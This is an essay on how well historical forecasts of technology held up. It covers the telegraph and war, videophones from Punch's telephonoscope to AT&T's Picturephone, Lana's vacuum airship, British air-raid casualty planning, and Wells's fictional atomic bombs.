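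Britain and the United States came closest to war in those years in November 1861, when an American warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. The cable of 1858 had stopped working long before. Even the American minister in London heard nothing until the news came by ship in late November, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* calls the delay critical in keeping the incident from becoming a war.

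The delay was probably not the main reason for peace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* agrees that slow news gave people time to calm down, but puts more weight on how damaging a war would be. It also credits Prince Albert, who softened the British ultimatum before it was sent. The Journal of the Civil War Era's *Lessons in Diplomacy* (2017) adds that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had become far more cautious since the Crimean War. Still, the delay gave people on both sides who wanted to avoid a war several weeks to do so.

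In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, used the telegraph's speed to start a war. France had objected to a German prince becoming king of Spain, and the prince had withdrawn. The French ambassador then approached King Wilhelm at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that the prince's family would never try again. The king refused. An official telegraphed an account to Bismarck in Berlin, explaining that the king had since received the prince's confirmation that he had withdrawn, and so had nothing more to tell the ambassador.

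Bismarck cut the explanation from the text he gave to the press. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* prints the two versions side by side. In Bismarck's, the king simply refuses to see the ambassador again and sends an adjutant to say so. In his memoirs, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, Bismarck recalled telling his dinner guests, the war minister and the chief of staff, that Paris would know the text before midnight. He said it would act as "a red rag upon the Gallic bull", partly because of how he was distributing it. France declared war six days later.

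Bismarck had reason to exaggerate his cleverness in his memoirs, but a comparison of the two texts confirms the cuts. The telegraph did not create the quarrel, and his chief of staff had just advised him that if war was coming, Prussia would do better to have it soon. But the telegraph and the newspapers let him provoke two publics before diplomats could explain anything. According to the notes to Abeken and Bismarck's *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, Germans took the published text as proof of an unacceptable French demand, while the French took it as proof of Prussian rudeness.

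Nickles concludes that faster disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis was short. His case studies, which include the Trent affair, show that quick messages could make a crisis worse, but they cannot show that the telegraph made war more common overall.

The optimists of 1858 were right that the cable would bring the two continents into daily contact, but they wrongly assumed that nations fought because they were strangers, so that more contact could only reduce hostility. Writers later made the same assumption about aircraft. France and Prussia already knew each other in 1870, but they had a real conflict of interest, and one of the governments wanted a war. Prince Albert and Bismarck each edited a diplomatic message during a crisis, and the results differed because Albert was trying to avoid a war and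 Bismarck wanted one.

The forecasters of 1858 therefore earn half a point for social effects, because they were right about markets but wrong about peace. Those who expected the cable to carry prices and commercial news earn a full point for main use. Function and form were hardly in question, as the telegraph already worked on land. Buchanan's hope of perpetual peace and his proposal for a neutral cable both failed. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German cables in the English Channel.

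## The telephone and the videophone

Telegraph customers had to send their words through clerks, but the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in March 1876, let them talk to each other directly. George du Maurier imagined adding a picture in "Edison's Telephonoscope", a cartoon for the almanac that the humour magazine Punch published in December 1878. According to the caption, a couple in Wilton Place, a wealthy part of London, set up "an electric camera-obscura" over their bedroom mantelpiece every evening to see and talk to their children in Ceylon. The father asks his daughter Beatrice to come closer so that he can whisper, then asks who the charming young lady is on Charlie's side in the game behind her. Beatrice promises to introduce them when the game is over.

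Terra Media's *Edison's Telephonoscope* estimates that the screen is about two metres wide, or 2.7 times its height. Du Maurier overlooked the time difference. Ceylon is more than five hours ahead of London, so if the parents are about to go to bed, their children are playing outdoors before dawn.

*Visions of Electric Media* (Roberts, 2019) traces the first printed mention of something like an electronic screen to 1877. In November 1878, the Wellington Evening Post article *Mr. Edison's Next Invention* reported that Thomas Edison was experimenting with sending light by wire and expected, within a year, "to make you see a man a hundred miles away".

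Roberts argues that Punch's readers would have taken the cartoon as a joke about Edison, not as a prophecy. Edison had shown a giant ear trumpet that year, which he originally called the "telephonoscope", and his October announcement of an electric light had set off a furious debate. The same almanac included a joke about Edison's anti-gravitation underclothing. This is good evidence that du Maurier meant the cartoon as a joke, but the picture still resembles a video call.

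### Robida's crystal plate

The French illustrator Albert Robida imagined a way of life centred on the "téléphonoscope" in his novel *Le Vingtième Siècle* (*The Twentieth Century*, 1883), set in the 1950s. His only technical description of it, which Lacaze (2015) quotes, is of a simple crystal plate set into a wall or placed over the fireplace like a mirror. Almost all the screens in the drawings are oval.

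Robida imagined many more uses. His characters watch plays from their armchairs, talk to absent relatives and look over a shop's goods before ordering. Newspaper readers watch a battle in the Sahara, and students follow lessons at home. The Public Domain Review's *The Future Imagined in Albert Robida's La vie électrique (1890)* describes an 1890 sequel in which scattered families gather by screen around a virtual dinner table, and two lovers court without their families' approval.

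Du Maurier's and Robida's predictions were not independent. *Histoire de la télévision* (2023) calls the Punch cartoon an obvious source for Robida, and adds that the journalist Abraham Dreyfus had written about a téléphonoscope in between. Robida also had a real model for his theatre at home, because visitors to the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881 had listened to the Opera by telephone. The sound half of his idea soon became a business. In 1893 Theodore Puskás started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that offered news, share prices and parliamentary reports by day and plays and concerts in the evening. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* (2025), but radio later made such services obsolete.

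Roberts reports that when Edison announced a "far-sight machine" in 1889, journalists worried that men would use it to watch women undress and that strangers would listen in on private conversations.

### Forster's glowing plate

In "The Machine Stops" (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster gave a similar device to everyone on Earth and imagined how they would live. Each person has a small underground room with buttons for food, music, baths and conversation. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one. She lectures on Australian music from her armchair to listeners in their own rooms. When her son Kuno calls from the other side of the world, she waits fifteen seconds for a round plate in her hands to light up. Kuno wants her to visit in person, complaining, "I see something like you in this plate, but I do not see you."

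In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), Vashti thinks the videophone's picture is good enough for all practical purposes. People in her world find it improper to touch each other, and they have let one Machine provide everything they need, so they die when it breaks down.

Forster later described the story as a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells, whose utopias ran on efficient machinery. He used the kind of extrapolation that Le Guin criticised, but he imagined that a picture of someone might come to replace their company, a drawback that Robida's cheerful subscribers never notice.

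### The Picturephone

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a working two-way television system by 1930, with booths for the callers. Later predictions about videophones are therefore early forecasts of a technology that already existed. AT&T had more at stake than any other forecaster.

AT&T showed its Picturephone to large crowds at the 1964 New York World's Fair, which also prompted the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov to predict telephones with screens. That summer the company opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service* reports that about 70 people tried the booths in the first six months and that AT&T had removed them by 1968.

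AT&T took this as a reason to improve the machine. According to Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research*, it surveyed 99 professionals in companies and non-profit organisations. In 1969 it tried out forty sets between the Pittsburgh and New York offices of the manufacturer Westinghouse. Jim Fisk, the president of Bell Laboratories, said in 1968 that any remaining scepticism was "only a replay of the skeptical response" that Bell had met with the telephone. His argument is an example of the selection effect, because he remembered the doubters who had been wrong about a successful invention and left out those who had been right about failed ones.

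On 30 June 1970 the mayor of Pittsburgh, Peter Flaherty, and the head of the aluminium company Alcoa, John Harper, made the first call on the new commercial videophone service. The service opened the next day at eight local companies. New York was supposed to start at the same time but withdrew because its network was not good enough. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) gives the price as $150 for installation and $160 a month, which included 30 minutes of calls. The monthly fee was worth more than $1,000 in 2020 money.

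Invention & Technology and Digital Trends both report that AT&T forecast a million videophones by 1980, but they differ on 1975, with the former giving 100,000 subscribers and the latter 50,000 sets. Invention & Technology also gives a forecast of three million subscribers by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. The total reached 453 in 1974, and by 1978 the service had practically disappeared. AT&T had spent an estimated $500 million on the project and overestimated demand at least a hundredfold.

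### Why so few people wanted one

The machine had obvious faults. Its screen was about five inches square and showed a black-and-white picture of 250 lines, half as many as ordinary television. One early user complained, "There's no color. You're gray. I'm gray." The picture used about 300 times as much network capacity as the voice. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of the telephone's one, and an amplifier every mile to keep the signal strong. Subscribers also had almost nobody to call. Pittsburgh had 33 sets, so a subscriber could see at most 32 other people, who were probably colleagues or business contacts. Phonograph letters had failed partly for the same reason.

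A. Michael Noll, who had worked at Bell Laboratories, argues in *Anatomy of a failure* that neither technology nor cost explains the result, because seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users. AT&T's next attempt, the colour VideoPhone of 1992, gave this view some support. It worked over a single ordinary line and also failed, though its picture was small and changed at most ten times a second. *Prospects for video telephony* replied that Noll had overstated the case, that costs and technical barriers were falling, and that people at home would use video mainly for routine social calls.

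The historian Kenneth Lipartito objected to the word "failure". His *Picturephone and the information age* (2003) treats innovation as a slow process of recruiting users and finding new uses, during which a device needs a first group of enthusiasts. According to the summary of his article in *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), AT&T never recruited one. Lipartito also stresses that the company was planning a single network for voice, data, text, graphics and video, an idea the internet later realised. That is a fair point about AT&T's vision, but the forecast was still wrong, because the company had told its planners to expect subscribers to the Picturephone itself.

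After another videophone flopped in 2000, Invention & Technology concluded that the Picturephone was the technology of the future and "always will be". It acknowledged that video calls were popular among homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley, but called this a niche.

Video calling grew from this niche into a much larger market. Skype offered free video calls from 2006, and Apple added FaceTime to the iPhone in 2010. Software could now compress video by sending mainly what changed from one frame to the next, so a call could travel over an ordinary internet connection at no charge per minute. People also no longer had to buy a videophone, because the laptops and smartphones they bought for other reasons came with cameras, and most of their friends and relatives already had such a device. When COVID-19 lockdowns kept people at home, daily participants in Zoom video meetings rose from about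 10 million in December 2019 to more than 300 million in April 2020.

This history is hard to reconcile with Noll's claim that cost had little to do with it. Seeing the other person may add only a little to most calls, as he said, but that is enough for people to use video when it is free. For a quick question, many people still prefer a voice call or a text message.

### Three visions and the modern screen

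Robida's list of uses has held up well. Families and couples talk by video, students take classes on screen, and viewers follow wars from their living rooms. People watch plays and films at home, though usually as recordings. Shoppers look at goods on a screen before ordering, but they mostly see stored photographs rather than a live view of the shop. Robida expected one fixed device to do all this. For decades, people used televisions for entertainment and war news and telephones for conversation, until computers and smartphones combined these uses.

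| | Du Maurier | Robida | Forster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Half | Half | Half |
| Main use | Right | Right | Right |
| Social effects | Wrong | Half | Half |
| Total | 2½ | 3 | 3 |

The scores for main use are generous. Du Maurier gets credit for family calls, Robida for home entertainment and Forster for talk and lectures, because each is a leading use of some modern screen. Du Maurier gets nothing for social effects because he showed none beyond one contented household. Robida gets half a point because screens did bring distant events and teachers into the home, but he hardly considered their drawbacks. Forster correctly predicted that people would lecture, work and keep up friendships from separate rooms, but he also expected them to lose the wish to meet. Most people who lived something like Vashti's life in 2020 were glad to stop.

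These scores don't measure when people would want a videophone or how many would pay for one, the two things AT&T most needed to know. The company correctly expected people to use it mainly for face-to-face talk, but it was wrong about the date by roughly a quarter of a century, and there was hardly any demand at the price it charged. Edison's forecast of 1878 also had the right function and the wrong date. Bell Laboratories sent live pictures of a man from Washington to New York in 1927, nearly half a century after Edison's deadline. Du Maurier and Forster avoided such errors because they gave no dates or sales figures.

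### Who was right about the ordinary telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined forecasts of the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his colleagues went through what inventors, telephone managers, journalists and social scientists had written between 1876 and the Second World War, sorted the predictions by subject and compared them with what had happened. Most of the predictions were about when the telephone would be available, how people would use it, what side effects it would have, how it would interact with other technologies and how it could serve social goals. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which applied the same method to 244 statements about the internet, notes that Pool found little market analysis in the telephone predictions.

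Predictions about the telephone's effects on society varied in accuracy. Elon University lists some that Pool recorded, including that the telephone would strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, change how armies fought and let people move out of the cities. The last was half right. The telephone helped people live and work in suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, since tenants no longer needed messengers to carry every note up and down. The telephone did not defeat crime, a hope spread by journalists and reformers but not by the people building the telephone system or by experts in law enforcement.

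Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Bell did this in a letter to investors, written from London in March 1878. He compared telephone wires to gas and water pipes, and proposed running them from homes, shops and factories to a central office, "establishing direct communication between any two places in the city". The first commercial exchange had opened in Connecticut only two months earlier, with 21 subscribers.

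Linking every pair of 1,000 telephone subscribers with a private wire would take 499,500 wires (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), while linking each subscriber to a central office takes 1,000. The central office therefore made it plausible that ordinary households and shops could afford a telephone, and that each new subscriber would make the service more useful to the rest.

Technical knowledge alone was not enough to foresee the telephone's commercial value. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph was interesting scientifically but had "no commercial value at present". William Orton, the president of Western Union, understood the market for telegrams as well as anyone, but in 1876 he turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. He is said to have called the telephone an electrical toy. American Heritage attributes his decision to how clearly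 he saw the world as it was in 1876, including Western Union's seven thousand telegraph offices.

Pool's explanation calls for some caution. Bell and the early telephone managers were building the system they described, so they made some of their forecasts come true. Pool warned that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction", meaning that it is difficult to say what a technology caused, even afterwards. Book and Frontani also cite a test in which high-school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at predicting whether a technology would succeed.

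The Picturephone is a harder test of Pool's standard. AT&T had excellent engineers, carried out market research and controlled most of the American network, so by that standard it should have done well. But surveys and a trial inside one large company could not show whether people would pay for the service themselves. The public booths did test this, and hardly anyone had used them.

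## Flying machines and war from the air

In his 1670 book *Prodromo*, the Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi explained how his airship would fly, whereas Du Maurier and Robida never explained how their screens worked. His explanation was wrong, but he correctly foresaw what such a ship could do in war.

Lana's ship was a boat hanging from four large copper globes emptied of air. Linda Hall Library's *Francesco Lana Terzi* (2018) traces the idea to Otto von Guericke's experiments with emptied copper spheres at Magdeburg, which Lana almost certainly knew from a summary published in 1657. An object floats in air if it weighs less than the air it pushes aside. Lana measured the density of air as 1/640 that of water, not far from the true value of about 1/800. He also knew that a globe twice as wide pushes aside eight times as much air but needs only four times as much metal for a shell of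 the same thickness, so a large enough globe would have to rise.

### Why the globes would collapse

The atmosphere presses on every square metre of a surface with the weight of about ten tonnes. An ordinary container survives because the air inside pushes back, but an emptied globe has only its shell. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin (2019), in *Vacuum Balloon*, set out the calculation in three steps:

1. **Thickness.** A shell can float only if its thickness, divided by its radius, is no more than the density of air divided by three times the density of the shell. For copper this is about 1/21,000, so a globe seven metres across could have walls no thicker than 0.17 mm, even with no boat to carry.
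2. **Crushing.** The stress in such a shell is 1.5 times atmospheric pressure, multiplied by the density of the shell and divided by the density of air. For copper this comes to about 1,000 megapascals, several times what the metal can bear. The radius does not appear in the formula, so a bigger globe would be no safer.
3. **Buckling.** A thin shell crumples long before the pressure crushes the metal, because any small dent deepens. The pressure it can resist depends on the stiffness of the material and the square of the thickness divided by the radius. A perfect copper globe would buckle at about 0.3% of atmospheric pressure.

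Even a perfect diamond globe would fail at about a fifth of atmospheric pressure. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin propose a sandwich of two ceramic skins around an aluminium honeycomb, which in their computer model withstands 2.65 times atmospheric pressure. Real shells have flaws, so a cautious engineering rule would cut that figure by four-fifths, to about half an atmosphere, which is too little to keep the globe from collapsing. The balloons that flew in 1783 avoided the problem because they contained hot air or hydrogen, which pushes outwards as hard as the atmosphere pushes in.

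### A correct inference from an impossible ship

Lana wrote that he did not try to build his flying ship because God would not allow the invention to succeed. It would disturb civil government, and "no City can be secure against attack", according to Robert Hooke's 1679 English translation, which Watson quotes in *Three Prophetic Aeronautical Prints*. Lana thought the flying ship could come down over a town and land soldiers, overturn ships at sea, or burn ships, castles and cities with "Fire-balls" dropped from beyond the range of guns. Fellows of the Royal Society heard the chapter at two meetings in 1679, from a manuscript catalogued as *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6*.

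Lana's warning did not depend on the globes, so their failure did not refute it. It assumed only that the ship could hover over a city and that the people below could not hit it. The first assumption holds for any aircraft that can reach its target. The second was true of seventeenth-century guns but only partly true of later ones, and people who wrote about bombers in the 1930s made the same mistake of assuming that defenders could not hit them.

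Such ideas became common after 1783. Watson reproduces prints from about 1803 and 1804 in which balloons fire on troops, bomb the British fleet and carry French soldiers across the Channel, while other soldiers cross in barges and through a tunnel. Watson therefore finds nineteenth-century predictions about aircraft "not particularly surprising".

### Tennyson, Kipling and Wells

In Alfred Tennyson's poem "Locksley Hall" (1842), the young speaker recalls a vision of the future. He saw the skies "fill with commerce" as pilots brought down "costly bales". Then "the nations' airy navies" fought overhead, until peace came under "the Parliament of man, the Federation of the world". This is an early vision of both the cargo plane and the bomber, written when nobody could steer a balloon against the wind. Air trade and air war largely arrived in the opposite order, since air forces fought a world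 war before airlines carried much freight. After a second world war, governments founded the United Nations but kept their own armies. Tennyson may not have shared his speaker's hope for peace. In an 1886 sequel, the same speaker, now old, doubts that war will ever end.

Rudyard Kipling set "With the Night Mail" (1905) in the year 2000. A mail airship crosses from London to Quebec overnight, flying at an assigned height, guided by light beams from the ground and weather reports sent by wireless. An Aerial Board of Control manages the world's air traffic and in practice governs the world, because nations may fight only if they do not interfere with the traffic. Airships and the Wright brothers' aeroplane had already flown, so the story is an early fictional forecast. Kipling was right about how people would run an air route but wrong about the gas-filled ships. The nearest real counterpart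 to his board, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets technical standards but does not govern. Like the telegraph's admirers in 1858, Kipling expected traffic between nations to displace war.

In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), H. G. Wells imagined a German airship fleet crossing the Atlantic and setting fire to New York. *The "Vaterland" Is Disabled*, a chapter reprinted by HackerNoon, describes American squadrons attacking the Germans, who are tired and short of ammunition, above the burning city. Other powers join the war, credit and food supplies fail, and civilisation collapses. Wells reasoned that an airship could wreck a city but could not carry enough men to occupy or police it, so each side could ruin the other without being able to win.

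The table scores Wells on military aircraft, his main subject, and the others on flying in general.

| | Lana | Tennyson | Kipling | Wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Wrong | Wrong | Half | Half |
| Main use | Half | Half | Right | Half |
| Social effects | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2½ |

Lana designed a vessel for travellers but wrote at length about attacks. Tennyson gave his aircraft sails and left out passengers, though carrying them became the main business of aviation. Wells relied mostly on airships, which bombed London in 1915 but were soon replaced by aeroplanes, and he paid little attention to reconnaissance and support for armies. All four get half a point for social effects. Lana and Wells were right that cities would come under attack but wrong that government would break down. Tennyson foresaw the fighting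 but not what would follow it. Kipling foresaw international rules for air traffic but missed the wars.

### Fifty casualties per ton

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and killed 1,413 people. The worst raid came on 13 June 1917, when 20 Gotha bombers killed 162 people in London, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). British officials spent the next two decades working out what a larger air force could do.

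In 1924, the main assumption of the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, was that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties, a third of them fatal. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Richard Titmuss's 1950 official history of wartime social policy (hosted on ibiblio), describes how they arrived at this figure. Sixteen night raids on London had caused 1,088 casualties with an estimated 21 tons of bombs, or 52 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to fifty.

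This was weak evidence. Titmuss's second chapter, ibiblio's *The Expected Consequences*, points out that two raids had caused more than 40% of the casualties. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Excluding these people and correcting the weight of bombs to the official air history's figure of about 24½ tons lowers the rate to about 38 casualties per ton.

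By 1937, most senior civil servants no longer knew where the figure of fifty casualties per ton of bombs had come from, but they kept multiplying it by rising estimates of German bombing. In 1924 the Air Staff had expected 100 tons on London in the first day and less afterwards. In 1937 it expected up to 3,500 tons in the first day and 644 tons a day in the following weeks. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties per ton, those totals imply about 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

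Departments planned on this basis. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month. By the end of 1937, factories had made 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks. In April 1939, local authorities received a million burial forms.

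Officials were just as worried about panic. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and Winston Churchill predicted in 1934 that three or four million people would flee London. The police asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control the expected exodus. In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's casualty estimates, that would mean three to four million mental cases in six months.

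### What the bombs did

German bombs, flying bombs, rockets and long-range guns killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom during the war, according to HyperWar Foundation's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. Aircraft bombs killed 51,509 of them. Titmuss's table of deaths by year shows that most came in 1940 and 1941. The planners had therefore expected about ten times as many deaths in sixty days as occurred in more than five years. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) combines the highest official assumptions into a forecast of more than two million people killed or seriously injured, and reaches a similar result.

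Planners overestimated both the weight of bombs that would be dropped and the number of casualties per ton, and the two errors multiplied each other. Titmuss reports in ibiblio's *Arithmetic of Stress* that German aircraft dropped less on London in the whole war than the planners had expected in the first fortnight, even though from the summer of 1940 they could fly from bases in France, much closer than those the planners had assumed. Better evidence was available for the number of casualties per ton.

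| Raids | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|
| London by day, 1917–18 | 121 |
| London by night, 1917–18 | 52 |
| All of Britain, 1914–18 | 16 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | About 72 |
| Barcelona, almost the whole civil war | 17 |
| Large British cities by night, 1940–41 | 15 to 20 |

The planners took the figure of 72 casualties per ton from a few raids in which 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. The lower figure for Barcelona was based on 730 tons. It reached the Home Office around the middle of 1939, but Titmuss could not tell from the files whether every department had seen it. The planners had a reason not to apply Britain's 1914–18 average to London, because it included bombs that fell in open country, but they had less reason to treat London's few worst nights as typical.

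The mass panic did not happen either. Titmuss shows in *Argument of Strain* (ibiblio) that Greater London lost about 17% of its civilian population in the months around the outbreak of war, before any serious bombing, and only about 12% between June 1940 and June 1941. At the peak, about one Londoner in seven slept in a Tube station or public shelter. According to a 1950 review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator, officials had to coax people into leaving.

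It is harder to tell whether bombing caused mental harm that was less visible. Titmuss found that fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Durodie, Jones and colleagues, 2004) also reports little evidence of a marked rise in admissions, but notes that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital and that some distress may have appeared as stomach or heart complaints. Croft (2016) found that doctors at the time disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was, and argues that official policy helped create the impression that there was little of it. These doubts concern people who suffered while carrying on with their lives, and do not support the forecast of millions of cases of acute panic and hysteria.

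In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that a quarter of the bomb load would be gas, though it called the use of gas "problematical". Germany never dropped any gas on Britain.

The planners were too optimistic about homelessness. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily, and bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941. Officials had estimated how many houses bombs would destroy but had hardly considered where the occupants would go. Scientists overlooked the problem too. In June 1940 two of them forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry, and a 1947 government publication claimed that the real raid had "exactly confirmed" their figures. Titmuss found that only 330 bombers had come, with half the expected number of bombs. If the totals did match, each bomb must have done about twice as much harm as the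 scientists had calculated.

### Did the warning defeat itself?

A defender of the planners could argue that the death toll was low because their warning worked. People who hear that bombs will kill 600,000 of them build shelters and send their children away, so fewer die. This argument is reasonable, but it can excuse any failed forecast unless someone checks how many lives the precautions saved.

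Without shelters, the rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton might have been roughly 23 to 30. The Ministry of Home Security surveyed several South London boroughs in December 1940 and found that only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. It estimated that if all of them had done so, medium-sized bombs would have killed or seriously injured half as many. This implies that the risk outside a shelter was about three times the risk inside. If the risk is 1 inside and 3 outside, the average for an evenly split population is 2. Moving everyone inside halves that average to 1, while moving everyone outside raises it by 50%, to 3.

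Evacuation also saved lives by leaving fewer people under the bombs. If London lost 17% of its people in 1939 and another 12% in 1940–41, and nobody returned in between, its population would have fallen by about 27%. Adjusting for that would raise the casualty rate to between 31 and 41, still well below the 50 to 72 that the planners used. This adjustment favours the planners, because many people did return. The planners' figure of 50 also came from a city where people were already taking shelter, since as many as 300,000 Londoners had crowded into the Tube on one night in February 1918.

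This defence of the forecasts is weaker for the weight of bombs. Fear of the bomber encouraged Britain to build radar and fighters, which helped push the Germans into bombing at night. But the Air Staff had already allowed for fighters, ground defences, bad weather and other factors when it cut its estimate from 2,250 tons a day to 644. The later bombing of Germany provides another check on the whole calculation. The US Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) reported that the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs on Germany and other targets in Europe, and estimated that about 300,000 German civilians died. British planners had expected twice as many deaths from about 36,000 tons.

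Precautions may have done more to prevent panic. Titmuss called evacuation and shelters "safety-valves" that helped even people who never used them, because they knew they could. But the government had resisted deep shelters for fear that people would refuse to come out, and Londoners took over the Tube stations to shelter in during September 1940. The ministry also received evidence against the psychiatrists' forecast before the war. In May 1939, about seven months after their report, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the ministry that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute neuroses there.

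The defence is most plausible for gas. In *ARP* (1938), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane explained that a good mask kept its wearer safe in air containing one part in a thousand of phosgene. Without a mask, a single breath of that air would probably be fatal. Millions of masks therefore made a gas attack much less useful to Germany. Fear of British retaliation was another reason not to use gas, and the absence of gas attacks cannot show which reason mattered more.

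The warning also had unintended effects. Churchill later wrote that ministers who considered standing up to Hitler had to picture "ruin and slaughter" in London. Britain had other reasons for avoiding war in 1938, including a weak army and a public that remembered the last war. But to the extent that ministers gave way at Munich because they believed the casualty figures, the forecast made Hitler's threats more effective.

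## Atomic bombs in fiction before 1945

H. G. Wells imagined weapons he called "atomic bombs" in a novel he wrote in 1913, thirty-two years before anyone exploded one. *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) describes a war in which two men in one aeroplane could use them to turn the centre of Berlin into a volcano. The bombers that British planners feared in the 1930s, by contrast, carried ordinary explosives and gas.

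### What Soddy knew

Wells took his physics from the British chemist Frederick Soddy and dedicated the novel to Soddy's book on radium. In 1902 Soddy and Ernest Rutherford had found that radioactivity comes from atoms of one element breaking up and turning into another. They concluded that matter holds an enormous store of energy. Literary Hub's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb* quotes Soddy's warning that anyone who controlled this energy could "possess a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose".

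Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium*, also wrote that people who controlled atomic energy could thaw the poles and turn the world into a Garden of Eden, though "a single mistake" might return them to a primitive state. In the novel, a professor called Rufus gives an Edinburgh audience almost the same speech. Soddy thought such control was "no doubt, far off".

The obstacle was that nobody could make a radioactive element break up faster. Rufus holds up a bottle containing 14 ounces of uranium and says that it stores at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. This was a good estimate. By modern figures, that much uranium would release the energy of about 280 tons of coal as it decayed into lead, but the process would take billions of years. Splitting every atom in two would release about four times as much energy, almost at once.

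In 1913 nobody knew that an atom could split in this way. James Chadwick did not discover the neutron until 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can easily enter the nucleus of an atom. The idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one nucleus set off the next, came in 1933. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938.

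In Wells's novel, the chemist Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate in 1933. Atomic engines follow twenty years later, putting millions of people out of work and producing gold as waste. In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) had likewise expected the energy to matter far more than the new elements.

### Bombs that burn for weeks

The explosive in Wells's bombs is Carolinum, an imaginary artificial element. The bombs work in four steps:

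1. An airman lifts a black sphere two feet across by its handles and bites a celluloid stud to let in air.
2. The air activates a chemical coating, which makes the surface of the Carolinum start to disintegrate.
3. He drops the sphere over the side by hand. It reaches the ground still mostly solid, and melts its way into the soil and rock.
4. The disintegration spreads inwards and creates a small volcano that nobody can approach or put out.

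Carolinum, the fictional element in Wells's bombs, releases half its remaining energy every 17 days, so an eighth is left after 51 days. The craters erupt for weeks, months or years, depending on the size of the bomb and how far its contents scatter.

Wells had taken this pattern from radioactive decay, which is fastest at the start and then slows down. Soddy's physics had given him roughly the right amount of energy, but an atomic bomb releases it through a chain reaction, which speeds up. If each split nucleus causes two more to split, the number doubles at every step, and about 81 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Each step takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes about a millionth of a second.

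The war sets the Central European powers against France, Britain and a Slav Confederacy. It starts with ordinary armies and turns atomic when Central European aircraft bomb the Allied headquarters in Paris. A French pilot and his bomb-thrower take revenge on Berlin with three bombs, the last of which explodes in their aeroplane. Other bombs break the Dutch sea walls. One power after another attacks for fear of being attacked, and by the spring of 1959 nearly 200 craters are burning. Governments collapse, but armed bands can still make bombs. A French ambassador then persuades 93 rulers, ministers, scientists and other prominent people to meet in a mountain meadow at Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. They declare a single world republic and set out to take control of all the Carolinum and every plant that makes it.

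| Element | In the novel | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of energy | The inside of heavy atoms | The same | Right |
| Trigger | A chemical speeds up decay | Neutrons cause a chain reaction | Wrong |
| Duration | Weeks to years | About a millionth of a second | Wrong |
| Lasting radiation | Old bomb sites stay radioactive | Fallout contaminates land | Right |
| Delivery | Airmen drop bombs by hand | Aircraft, then also missiles | Half |
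| Owners | Several great powers, then armed bands | One state in 1945, nine now | Half |
| War | Bombs destroy most of the world's capitals | Two cities in 1945, none since | Wrong |
| Aftermath | A world republic | Rival states and some inspections | Wrong |

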